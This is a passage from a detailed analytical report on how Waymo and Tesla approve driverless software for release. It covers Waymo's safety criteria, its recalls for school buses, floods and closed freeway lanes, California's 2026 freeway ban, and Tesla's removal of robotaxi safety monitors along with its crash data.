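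Rates from ordinary days may still be poor predictors of performance in a citywide emergency. Waymo told the CPUC that 829 of its cars operated in the area affected by a San Francisco power cut at some point between noon and 11 p.m. on December 20, 2025. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes send requests to remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and many cars may do so at once in a blackout.

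Waymo's staff keep a list of reasonably foreseeable situations that could seriously injure someone, and track how quickly they discover new ones. If they keep finding new kinds, many more probably remain unknown. Of Waymo's criteria, this one is the most likely to have exposed Cruise's mistake, but only if someone had listed a pedestrian trapped under a stopped car. Its usefulness therefore depends heavily on who decides what is foreseeable.

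Waymo also allows some known risks to remain at release. Staff rate each risk by likelihood and severity, and any risk still above "very low" after they have tried to reduce it becomes an escalated issue. Someone must review and approve each issue, and staff must resolve it within a set time. As written, the criterion doesn't require them to resolve every issue before release. That is realistic for software this complex, but it means a version can carry passengers while engineers are still working on risks rated above "very low."

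### Who approves a release

Waymo begins setting targets for a release before there is a version to judge. Each evaluation method has an owner, a technical expert who runs it and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff turns these recommendations into proposed targets for each planned release. The Safety Board, made up of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, then approves or changes them.

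When a version is ready for review, each owner writes a report on its performance and presents it to the other two groups. The steering committee considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the decision and is accountable for it.

Setting the targets first makes it harder to adjust the standard to fit a version the company already wants to release. Suppose the target is 1.0 predicted injury crashes per million miles, and a version scores 1.1 shortly before a planned launch. The board has to explain why it is accepting a miss, whereas without a target on record its members could easily persuade themselves that 1.1 had always been good enough. The protection is limited because the same board approves both the targets and the release, and can change the targets for the next version.

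Waymo can also reverse the decision after launch. On-call engineers can restrict all or part of the fleet at any hour, and a separate committee reviews problems reported by staff, riders and the public. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that in late 2025 the committee ordered an urgent fix for a software fault that sometimes led cars to drive past stopped school buses. The fault had first appeared in a regular driverless release that August.

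### Approving a version with conditions

The Safety Board decides whether and how Waymo may deploy a version. It can limit the operating domain, for example by excluding dense fog. It can order a phased rollout, in which a few cars receive the new software first while staff watch for unexpected behavior. It can also cap the fleet's total miles and divide them among cities according to how well the company understands each one.

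The expected number of crashes is the crash rate multiplied by the miles driven, so the mileage cap limits the harm even when the crash rate is uncertain.

This example uses invented numbers to show how these controls work together. Suppose Waymo wants to launch a new version in a city where 10% of driving is in heavy rain, compared with 1% in the cities it already serves. The target is at most 1.0 injury crashes per million miles. The predicted rate is 0.7 in dry weather and light rain and 1.5 in heavy rain, but Waymo has so little data on heavy rain that the true rate there could be as high as 4. The version meets its targets on the other eleven criteria.

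The predicted average for the new city is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.78, which meets the target. If the rate in heavy rain is really 4, the average rises to 1.03, just above the target. In the existing cities, the average would be only about 0.73 even in that worst case. So the weak evidence about heavy rain matters much more in the new city, although the software is the same.

The board approves driverless service in the new city only in dry weather and light rain, and caps it at 200,000 miles a month instead of the 2 million the company had planned. Cars with safety drivers will collect more data in heavy rain. Refusing the launch would also have kept the cars off the road in conditions they handle well.

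Under the original plan, the fleet would have driven 200,000 miles a month in heavy rain, with a worst case of 0.8 injury crashes a month. Sudden storms will still catch some driverless cars mid-trip. If this accounts for 2% of the capped mileage, the fleet will drive 4,000 miles a month in heavy rain, and the worst case will fall to 0.016 injury crashes a month, one-fiftieth of the original figure.

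Capping the miles also limits the evidence. By the 3/r rule, 200,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the rate is below about 15 per million miles, and that limit is far above the target of 1.0. A limited rollout therefore can't confirm the prediction about injuries, but it can reveal common signs of trouble, such as improper stops and near misses, before the whole fleet has the software.

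The board in the example also has to know in advance that heavy rain is the weak point. Waymo has sometimes added restrictions after an incident. In April 2026, one of its empty cars encountered a flooded road and kept going at reduced speed, and that same day the company tightened its limits on driving where fast roads might flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

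### Can one good result make up for a bad one?

No single criterion decides the outcome of a review. Favarò and colleagues write in the 2025 paper that no method covers every kind of risk with enough confidence, and that nobody can yet combine the different risks into one reliable number. Waymo's staff therefore judge all twelve results together. They tend to use newer criteria only as background information until they trust them.

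This leaves it unclear what happens when a version misses a target. In 2023, Favarò and colleagues wrote that a miss would delay approval and trigger immediate action. The 2025 paper adds that a single failing indicator seldom makes the overall risk unreasonable, and that no criterion formally takes priority. These statements are compatible if a miss starts an investigation that can still end in approval, but neither paper reports how often that happens.

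Koopman and Widen take the stricter view that an acceptably safe car must meet several requirements at once, including a lower risk than human drivers, no shift of risk onto vulnerable people and no negligent driving. By that standard, a car that drives negligently around pedestrians isn't acceptable, however few crashes it has overall.

A strict pass-or-fail rule would also reject some safe versions. Suppose each of the twelve measurements for a safe version has an independent 5% chance of missing its target through bad luck. The chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. Waymo's approach lets experts work out whether a miss reflects a real danger. They could also respond to a miss by collecting more evidence until the version clearly passes or fails. That would take longer, but it would keep them from excusing a weakness elsewhere because the crash prediction is strong.

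Weighing everything together is risky because people who want to launch can usually find a reason to discount an inconvenient result. They may call the data thin or the measure immature, and sometimes they will be right. The Safety Board includes product executives, who presumably have launches to deliver, and Waymo's written procedure doesn't rule out discounting results in this way.

### Who checks Waymo's judgment?

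Outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's targets are strict. Its 2025 paper, by Favarò and colleagues, deliberately leaves them out, with an X in place of the minimum frequency in the criterion for severe events. They reason that industry and regulators should agree on what to measure before agreeing on minimum values. Waymo has published some of its methods for setting targets elsewhere, but in 2020 it described the specific scenarios and metrics in its collision avoidance tests as proprietary.

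Waymo is right that there is little agreement on when a system is safe enough. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of automated-driving tests at several companies, found no generally effective way of deciding this. A company can still publish its own targets without waiting for others to adopt them. Koopman (2024) has urged companies to state their release criteria in advance and track the results, and Waymo has done only part of this. The Center for Auto Safety's *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) notes that most people affected by these cars can't fully vet the industry's claims.

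Waymo's main internal check on the procedure is the safety case. The safety framework produces the evidence for each release decision, and the safety case examines whether that framework can be trusted. For every criterion, the people who write the safety case must argue that the criterion is reasonable and that the evidence credibly shows the system meets it. They also record the limitations of each argument, the alternatives they considered, and why they rejected them.

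Waymo added these entries because people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want. It also gave the job to certified safety experts who had not developed or run the methods being examined. The owners of those methods review the text for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This separation of duties makes it more likely that someone will notice a weak argument. But everyone involved works for Waymo, and Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that a well-made argument doesn't imply a good driving system.

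Waymo has also used outside auditors. TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, reviewed its program for working with emergency responders in 2024. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had also audited its safety case program and its remote assistance program. The auditors read policy documents, interviewed staff and spent several days observing the remote assistance operation. They concluded that the safety case program met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for safety cases, and that both programs followed best practices from an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium.

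These audits are better evidence than Waymo's own description of its procedures, because an outsider checked whether staff follow them. But the audits covered processes, and an auditor can confirm that staff wrote down a counterargument without judging whether they answered it correctly. The industry guidance may also be an easy standard for Waymo to meet, since Waymo (2024) said it had spent years helping shape industry best practices.

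In some places, Waymo also needs approval from regulators. On November 21, 2025, California's DMV approved its plans to serve more of the state and to deploy a new vehicle, the Ojai. The CPUC did not approve the expansion until August 14, 2026, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*.

Waymo could most usefully add a record of past decisions, showing which targets each version missed, how long the company delayed that version and what conditions the board imposed. Favarò and colleagues write that single events have blocked an entire deployment and restricted others already under way, but they give no dates or details. Without such a record, outsiders have to judge Waymo's decisions mainly by what its cars do on the road, including on California's freeways. Nusca (2026) reported in *What California regulators want from Waymo* that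 the state barred the company's driverless cars from those freeways in November 2026.

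## Why did a good crash record not keep Waymo on the freeways?

On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that comparison excludes freeways. The DMV acted mainly because cars had driven into lanes closed for construction. The cars hadn't hit anything, so these incidents would not appear in any crash count. Closed lanes were also one of three problems, along with school buses and flooded roads, that continued after Waymo first tried to fix them.

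### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. According to the recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA in December 2025, its cars sometimes stopped and then set off again while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. Waymo's approval process had let this fault through in August, and the first known incident was on September 22. Engineers developed software changes in October, and every affected car had them by the time Waymo filed the report.

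When Waymo described the defect, it also mentioned features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles. The software may therefore have put too much weight on getting out of the way relative to staying still. Cruise's software made a similar mistake when it pulled a car over with a pedestrian underneath it.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it had counted came after the fix. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March. Both can be true if a later version of the software solved what the first fix had not. But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it, and schools are closed for much of the summer, so eight months without a citation is weaker evidence than it seems. The agency's count is also limited as evidence, because Waymo's fleet was growing and a larger fleet encounters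 more school buses. The number of incidents could therefore rise even if each car had become less likely to make the mistake.

### Flooded roads

Waymo's flooding recall followed an incident on April 20, 2026, when an empty car slowed for a flooded road but didn't stop. The road had a 40 mph limit, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

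Waymo tightened its weather limits that day and also updated its maps. NHTSA recorded these changes as an interim remedy while the permanent one was still under development.

A restriction like this can take effect within hours, but it protects people only if the company knows where the water will be. A map can mark roads that often flood, but it won't show that a drain blocked ten minutes ago. In May, about two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, which SFist (2026) attributed to extreme weather and to cars driving into flooded areas. Suspending all service is much more reliable, but it also takes cars off streets that they could have driven safely.

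### Closed lanes, from April to July

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025, after years of driving on the state's freeways without paying passengers. In its later recall report, Waymo listed cases of its cars entering closed sections of freeway, beginning five months after the launch.

| Dates in 2026 | What Waymo's cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
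| April 11 and 19 | Six drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures |
| May 18 | Seven drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere, then installed new software between June 16 and 29 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight closed-lane incidents | Waymo updated the software on November 6 |
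| November 9 | Three entered lanes that cones marked as closed | The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on November 11, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide |

Most of the detail about the spring comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and filed. Waymo's Field Safety Committee, which reviews incidents after release, met on April 20 and May 19, each time the day after several cars had entered a closure, and restricted freeway driving both times. These quick responses suggest that Waymo's monitoring of its cars on the road was working.

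But the April fix was too narrow, because it dealt mainly with closures that cars had entered by a ramp. In May, cars already on the freeway crossed a line of cones from the next lane. Waymo said the software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. One passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge.

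On June 1, Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information about how the cars drove around construction. A week later, it decided to recall all 3,871 cars that could then drive on freeways without a human.

In the first version of its report, filed with NHTSA on June 17, Waymo promised software improvements "to avoid entering a construction zone". According to the July version, the new software was better at recognizing these zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also slowed the car down when it might already be inside one, and Waymo let remote assistance staff do more if a car got in. Waymo would have had no reason to add the last two measures if it had expected the fix to work every time. It had reduced the risk and accepted that some would remain, which is normal for this kind of software, but it hasn't published how many further entries it considered acceptable.

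Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on June 25. News reports, including *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), put the return in late July. The June date probably refers to driving without public riders, and the July date to the paid service, which Waymo brought back gradually.

### The DMV steps in

The DMV cited two incidents in the Bay Area, which Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates to November 5 and 6. In the first, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the second, Highway Patrol cars were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, holding back the vehicles behind them to slow traffic. A Waymo car tried to get past, driving briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it.

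California's freeway restriction on Waymo took effect on November 11, but news reports differ on the date because the DMV didn't announce it until November 17. The department confirmed the earlier date in an email reported by Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The restriction applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, for testing and for commercial service. Waymo can still carry passengers on surface streets and can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

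The date of the three-car incident is less certain. The DMV gives November 5, but Waymo told NHTSA that three cars entered closed lanes on November 9. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, placed the Burlingame incident in the previous week, which fits November 9 better. There may have been two such incidents, or one reported with two dates. If Waymo's date is right, the cars entered the closed lanes three days after the company had updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

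After the DMV acted, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On November 19 it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that stopped when a police officer directing traffic signaled them to, but then didn't stay stopped. Waymo had corrected the second fault before it filed. On November 30, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's only remedy so far for the closed-lane problem was to keep the cars off freeways.

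Waymo had been more cautious in May, when it stopped freeway rides itself the day after seven cars entered a closure. In the fall it recorded eight closed-lane incidents over five weeks, issued an update and kept offering freeway rides until the DMV intervened. Waymo had already recalled its cars for this fault, so each new incident was evidence that the recall hadn't fully worked. The company therefore had good reason to stop sooner than it had in May, though eight scattered incidents may have looked less alarming than seven at once.

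The fall incidents also involved Waymo's sixth-generation driving system, which had the same problem. The June recall had covered only the fifth generation, because no other Waymo vehicles could yet use freeways without a human. Waymo therefore already knew about the problem when it let the sixth generation drive on freeways without a human.

### What the average leaves out

Waymo's average crash record could look excellent even if its cars had injured road workers on two dozen occasions, because an average weights each situation by how often it occurs, and closed freeway lanes make up a tiny share of Waymo's driving. Through June 2026, its cars had about 183 injury crashes on surface streets, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. If the 24 reported entries into closed freeway lanes were added to that count, and every one had injured somebody, the total would rise to 207 and Waymo's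 reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 80%.

Counting only severe harm makes such a problem easier to see. If all 24 entries had caused a serious injury or a death, Waymo's total in that category would rise from 3 to 27, compared with 58 for human drivers. Its reduction in severe harm would drop from 95% to 53%, but the cars would still look about twice as safe as people.

Road workers would have little reason to find a lower crash rate at city intersections reassuring, because cones and signs protect them only if drivers stay out of the closed lane. The overall crash rate can improve while a particular group, such as these workers, becomes less safe.

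A robotaxi fleet's mistakes also cluster in a way that human drivers' mistakes usually don't. When one driver misreads a row of cones, the next will often read it correctly. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a layout that confuses one is likely to confuse others. All 13 of the spring entries happened on three dates. A per-mile rate averages these entries over millions of miles, so it doesn't show that a road crew could face several cars in one night.

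Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher quoted in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), cautioned that changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make its older miles weaker evidence of how safe its cars are now. This applies especially to freeways, where Waymo had offered public rides for only a year, with a long break in the middle.

### Why a fix can pass its tests and fail on the road

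Engineers usually build the tests for a fix from the incidents that prompted it. A car that passes them has shown that it can handle the ramps in Phoenix and the cones in the Bay Area. But road crews set up closures in many other ways, with different spacing, lighting, signs and vehicles, so the next failure is likely to come from a layout nobody tested.

Even a realistic set of tests can be too small to reveal a remaining problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car used to enter one in every 100 closures it encountered, and the fix cuts that to one in 500. If the company runs the new software through 100 closures, the chance that it stays out of all of them is (1 − 1/500)^100, or about 82%. But a fleet that encounters 2,000 closures a month would still enter about four of them, putting cars among road workers.

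Making the car more cautious also creates risks. If the software treats every stray cone as the edge of a construction zone, the car will brake or swerve on an open freeway, where the traffic behind may not expect it. Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off when they delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms. Waymo attributed the May incidents to software that gave too much priority to other hazards, which suggests that its engineers had balanced these risks badly. A fix changes that balance, and testing it mostly on closures won't show much about how it affects ordinary driving.

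Waymo's incident counts don't establish whether the June software helped. Waymo reported 13 entries into closures in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. Those counts are too close to show a difference, especially since entries come in clusters, but the fix may still have helped because the fleet was larger in the fall. Both periods also begin and end with an incident, which makes the problem look more frequent than it may have been over the whole year. Waymo could settle the question by publishing how many closures its cars encountered in each period and how many they entered.

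Some of these failures count more heavily against Waymo's approval process than others. Flash floods and police cars weaving across a freeway are hard to predict. School buses and lane closures are routine, and any list of situations in which a driverless car could seriously injure someone should include both. Waymo's criteria on traffic law and severe events appear to cover them. Either its tests were too easy, or a weak result in one of these situations didn't stop the release. The company hasn't published enough to show which.

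### Was there an "imminent hazard"?

Waymo points out that the November construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Nor did the spring incidents, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. A Waymo spokesperson called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", and the company described the November recalls as standard steps in refining its technology.

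The lack of collisions is some evidence of safety, but 24 entries are a small sample. If each entry had the same independent chance of ending in a collision, 24 without one would show with 95% confidence only that the chance was below about 12%. The entries weren't independent, because cars followed one another into the same closures, so the record is weaker evidence than this calculation implies. The true chance may well be far below 12%, though, since a car that slows down among the cones will often have room to stop.

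The DMV based its finding on "recurring incursions" into zones where people and equipment were present, and noted that they had continued despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. That is a sound basis for acting before anyone is hurt, because waiting for a collision would leave road workers at risk while the regulator gathered more data. The restriction was also narrow, covering only the type of road where the fault had appeared. The rest of the service kept running, though some riders had longer trips.

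### What Waymo has to prove

To resume freeway service in California, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating domain. The DMV will review the company's corrections and keep the restriction in place if it finds that deficiencies remain. It hasn't given a timeline or announced a failure rate that Waymo must meet.

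Counting closures would work much better here than counting miles, because a car can drive a very long way without encountering a closure. By the 3/r rule, a company could show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000 if they encountered 3,000 in a row without entering any. With 100 test cars that each encountered five closures a night, that would take six nights. Waymo could realistically complete this test before it puts the public back on freeways, unlike a comparison of death rates.

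Waymo would have to vary the closures, since driving past the same five every night would mostly show that the car can handle those five. It would also have to decide how to count the times when the specialist in the car took over. A specialist who sees cones ahead won't wait to find out whether the software has noticed them, so engineers would again have to simulate what the car would have done. Counting every takeover as a failure would avoid that uncertainty but make the cars look worse than they are.

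## How did Tesla decide to take the human out of the car?

On January 22, 2026, Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis in Austin. It has published no equivalent of Waymo's twelve criteria, so outsiders don't know what results it required first or who approved the decision. They have to infer this from the public statements of its chief executive, Elon Musk, and from the crash reports that Tesla files with NHTSA.

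### Ten billion miles and no injuries

In January 2026, Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has a "super long tail of complexity", according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk*. In other words, rare situations are so varied that the software needs a huge amount of driving data to learn from enough of them. Musk had earlier put the figure at 6 billion, as Electrek noted. The miles come from customers who use Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in their own cars and have to watch the road.

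Tesla removed the first safety monitors before its customers had driven 10 billion supervised miles, and before their cars had reached the level of safety those miles were supposed to bring. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* reported that customers were driving about 14 million supervised miles a day at the start of 2026 and 29 million by late April, around the time the total passed 10 billion. At those rates, the total was probably between one and three billion miles short when the first monitors left.

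CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) points out that Musk was responding to a post about Nvidia's self-driving plans. He may only have meant that a rival was years behind, in which case Tesla has no public mileage threshold.

Musk described a different standard on an earnings call in April. He called "rigorous validation" the limiting factor for expansion, according to a transcript on Equibles, and said he did not want "a single accidental injury", according to the forum post *Tesla Q1 Earnings*. An outsider can't tell from either phrase what a new version must achieve before release. Tesla's cars had driven 380,000 paid miles without a monitor by late July, according to CTV News. By the 3/r rule, even driving that far without an injury would show only that the injury rate was below about 8 per million miles, which is twice the human benchmark in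 Waymo's cities.

### Promises and dates

Musk and Tesla have been much more specific about dates than about safety.

| When | What Musk or Tesla promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Unsupervised driving in Austin by June | The service opened in June with safety monitors |
| July 2025 | Rides for about half the US population by the end of the year | Tesla was still in two markets in January |
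| December 2025 | No monitors in Austin by the end of the month | Tesla began removing them on January 22 |
| January 2026 | Seven more metro areas by the end of June | Three had opened by then, and two more followed in July |
| October 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in 2027 | Not yet due |

The first two promises appear in Fortune (2025) and Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026), and the last appears in Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026).

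This record can support either side. If Musk's dates had determined the decision, Tesla would have launched without monitors in June 2025. Tesla missed those dates despite the public embarrassment, so something inside the company, whether its validation or a technical failure, was strong enough to delay removing the monitors.

But the dates do seem to have influenced smaller decisions. The Standard reported that Tesla announced its service in Tampa and Orlando the day before its July earnings call, after analysts had remarked on the slow expansion. Musk also has a personal stake in growth, because the pay package shareholders approved in 2025 includes a target of one million robotaxis in operation, according to Kothari.

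### From a few dozen cars to more than a thousand

The driverless service stayed very small for the first half of 2026. Crowd-sourced data from June showed roughly 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). The whole Austin fleet first appeared to be running without monitors in August, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026).

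Tesla's unsupervised mileage grew much faster after that. The company announced its millionth unsupervised mile on September 3 (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*) and had nearly doubled the total by the end of the month. In one week of October, it drove more miles in Austin than Waymo did, although Waymo still drove seven times as many nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

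Much of the new fleet consists of Cybercabs, two-seat cars that Tesla put into service in Austin on September 3. By late November, Texas had registered 1,107 of them, including 285 in a single day. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that riders had logged only 518, so registrations probably overstate the number carrying passengers. The Cybercab was operating in Austin and Dallas in early December, and Tesla planned to add Miami on December 10.

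The driverless Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, some of which assume that a car has these parts. Tesla certified the Cybercab without petitioning NHTSA. Another robotaxi company, Zoox, petitioned the agency about its own vehicle and received approval in July (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

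NHTSA opened an inquiry on the day the service began, asking how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain safety standards didn't apply (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency sent Tesla 21 requests for information, with answers due by October 30 (苏, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, 2026). The inquiry concerns the vehicle's equipment and won't establish how well the software drives. But the Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody who reaches a stranded one can simply get in and drive it away, and Tesla depends more on its remote staff.

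### What Tesla's crash reports revealed

Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes by early 2026 and 17 by May. Until May, it had NHTSA withhold its description of every crash as confidential business information, arguing that publication would harm it financially. Electrek found no other company reporting automated-driving crashes that did this. Tesla then released all 17 descriptions that month.

The unredacted crash descriptions mostly helped Tesla. EVwire summarized the crashes as largely low-speed contact, such as scraped curbs and clipped mirrors, and several cars were stopped when someone else hit them. Electrek, which had criticized the secrecy for months, agreed that other drivers had caused most of the crashes, so Tesla had withheld the evidence that best supported it. But the descriptions also revealed that a Tesla employee had been driving the car remotely in two of the crashes,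 which nobody could have known from the redacted versions.

By July the total had risen to 22. In both of the newest Austin crashes, another vehicle had reversed into the Tesla, though a field in Tesla's report on one of them lists its car as backing up too. A crash in Dallas was more worrying, though it happened at 5 mph. The car turned into a parking lot and hit a thin metal chain across the entrance, as another Tesla had done in Austin eight months earlier. Either Tesla hadn't fixed the problem, or its fix had worked for the first chain but not the second, much as Waymo's first fix for closed freeway ramps failed to keep its cars out of closed lanes.

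*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from the critical newsletter Motorhead (2026), gives the fullest recent count of crashes. It lists 43 from July 2025 through September 2026, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The crashes without a monitor began in May 2026, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September. Motorhead calls this a surge and concludes that crashes grew faster than mileage.

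By contrast, Tesla's mileage announcements suggest that the driverless cars' crash rate fell. The cars had 18 crashes in roughly their first million miles, through the end of August, and six in roughly their second million, in September. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The improvement could be smaller than it looks, because Tesla may have added easier routes and some September crashes may be missing. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into driver-assistance crash reports that Tesla had filed months late. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection.

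One of the driverless crashes in August or September sent someone to the hospital. It was probably the 5 mph Cybercab crash in Austin that *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes as causing a minor injury. If that was the only injury crash in nearly 2 million driverless miles, the true rate is probably below about 2.4 injury crashes per million miles. That upper bound is lower than the human benchmark of 3.77 across Waymo's cities but higher than the 1.95 for Phoenix, and Austin's own benchmark could be closer to either. This is encouraging for Tesla, and it is far better evidence than the company had when it started removing monitors.

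### When the backup driver is somewhere else

Even without a monitor in the car, humans can still drive it remotely. Tesla (2026) told Senator Edward Markey in March that its remote staff normally send the car guidance but may drive it as a last resort. They can take over only when the car has almost stopped, and the software limits them to 10 mph.

Motorhead counted five crashes in which a remote employee was driving, three of them after Tesla began removing monitors. In July 2025, one drove over a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May, a car got stuck on a dead-end street in Houston, and the employee driving it out hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. The speed limit kept these crashes minor, but the drivers hit fixed objects even at low speeds, which shows how hard it is to drive a car through its cameras.

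Electrek observed that every remote intervention in the crash reports had ended in a collision. That is true by definition, because interventions that went well don't produce crash reports. The important figures are how often the cars need a remote driver and how often that driver crashes. Markey had asked how often remote staff stepped in. Tesla didn't answer that question in its letter and said that some answers would reveal trade secrets. Waymo also declined to give a number, although it wrote that its staff had never driven a car remotely on the road.

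In four of the five cases, the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't continue before the employee took over. So the software had at least detected that it needed help, unlike Uber's in Tempe. Tesla still reported that its driving system was engaged in each crash, and in two reports it didn't record the remote driver in the designated field. Anyone counting crashes from the database alone would blame the software for a human's steering and miss that the software had got stuck.

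### What supervised miles can't show

Tesla collects data from its customers' driving on a scale no rival matches. Its customers drive 29 million miles a day, so in ten days they cover more distance than Waymo's driverless cars had in their history up to June 2026. If a situation arises once in 10 million miles, Tesla's fleet will record it about three times a day. These records are very useful for training software and for finding situations that engineers would not have thought to test.

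The same miles are poor evidence of how the car would drive alone because, as with Uber's test cars, nobody knows how many mistakes the drivers catch. Suppose supervised cars crash once every 5 million miles. If drivers catch 90% of the software's dangerous mistakes, the software by itself would crash about every 500,000 miles. If they catch 99.9%, it would crash about every 5,000 miles. The supervised record would be the same in both cases, and another 10 billion supervised miles wouldn't show which one is true.

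Engineers could learn whether each takeover was needed by simulating what would have happened without it, as Waymo does. Tesla probably has more takeovers to study than any other company, but its published safety figures cover collisions, not takeovers.

Those figures have problems even as a measure of supervised driving. Tesla's executives have claimed that a car using the software is up to ten times safer than one driven by a human. In a June letter described by Senator Markey's office (2026), Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that Tesla compares different kinds of crash outcomes and sets its own newer cars against the entire US fleet. Tesla also leaves out a crash if the driver switched the software off more than five seconds before it, while the federal reporting rule uses a 30-second window. Tesla therefore wouldn't count a crash if the software created the danger and the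 driver took control eight seconds before impact.

NHTSA opened an investigation into the supervised software after the two senators raised reports of dangerous driving at railroad crossings, and it expanded another over failures in poor visibility, according to a headline on Carscoops.

The monitors in the robotaxis hid the software's errors in the same way. Electrek argued in early 2026 that a crash every 55,000 miles with a monitor aboard was "not even close" to good enough for driverless service. The argument was weaker than it seemed, because many of those crashes turned out to be other people's fault. But the monitors may also have prevented crashes that would have been Tesla's fault. The best evidence for removing the monitors would be a record of how often they had stopped the car in the preceding months and what would have happened if they hadn't, but Tesla has not released one.

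### The same software in two states

When Tesla launched in Austin in June 2025, Texas didn't require a permit for driverless cars. Two days earlier, the governor had signed a law requiring one, but it had not yet taken effect. Tesla could therefore decide for itself when to remove the human monitors.

Tesla has not completed California's permit stages, so its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have a driver. In April, Musk said the service in Dallas and Houston used the same software as the Bay Area service.

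The roads could justify some of the difference, since human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. But Tesla hasn't given this as its reason for keeping drivers in the Bay Area. Mileage is unlikely to be the obstacle, because Tesla's driverless cars had covered about 40 times California's 50,000-mile minimum by the end of September. The safety case may be the harder requirement, because Tesla would have to explain in writing why it believes the cars are ready, and officials could reject it.

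### Was it too soon?

Tesla was cautious in practice during its first months without monitors. It ran a few cars in small areas, and it initially stopped Cybercab rides at 11 p.m., though it later allowed them around the clock. No driverless crash appeared in the federal data until May, and most crashes since then have been minor. If the software had been far from ready, the small fleet would have limited the number of people it could hurt. Waymo expanded in much the same way. Publishing a list of criteria would not by itself have made Tesla's cars safer.

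Nobody outside Tesla can tell whether it was careful or lucky. A small fleet protects the public only while it stays small, and Tesla expanded quickly in August and September, before it could have learned much from injury data. The results since then look reasonably good, but Tesla would have needed them before deciding to expand.

Tesla's next decision is much larger, because it has promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars next year. Its supervised software had 1.74 million active subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, according to 苏. Those customers drive almost anywhere, at any hour, not just in a few mapped neighborhoods with staff nearby. The driverless robotaxis had covered about 2 million miles by September. If all the miles customers now drive with the software were unsupervised, a dangerous fault that appeared once in that distance would occur more than a dozen times a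 day.

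## Did caution pay, and what does waiting cost?

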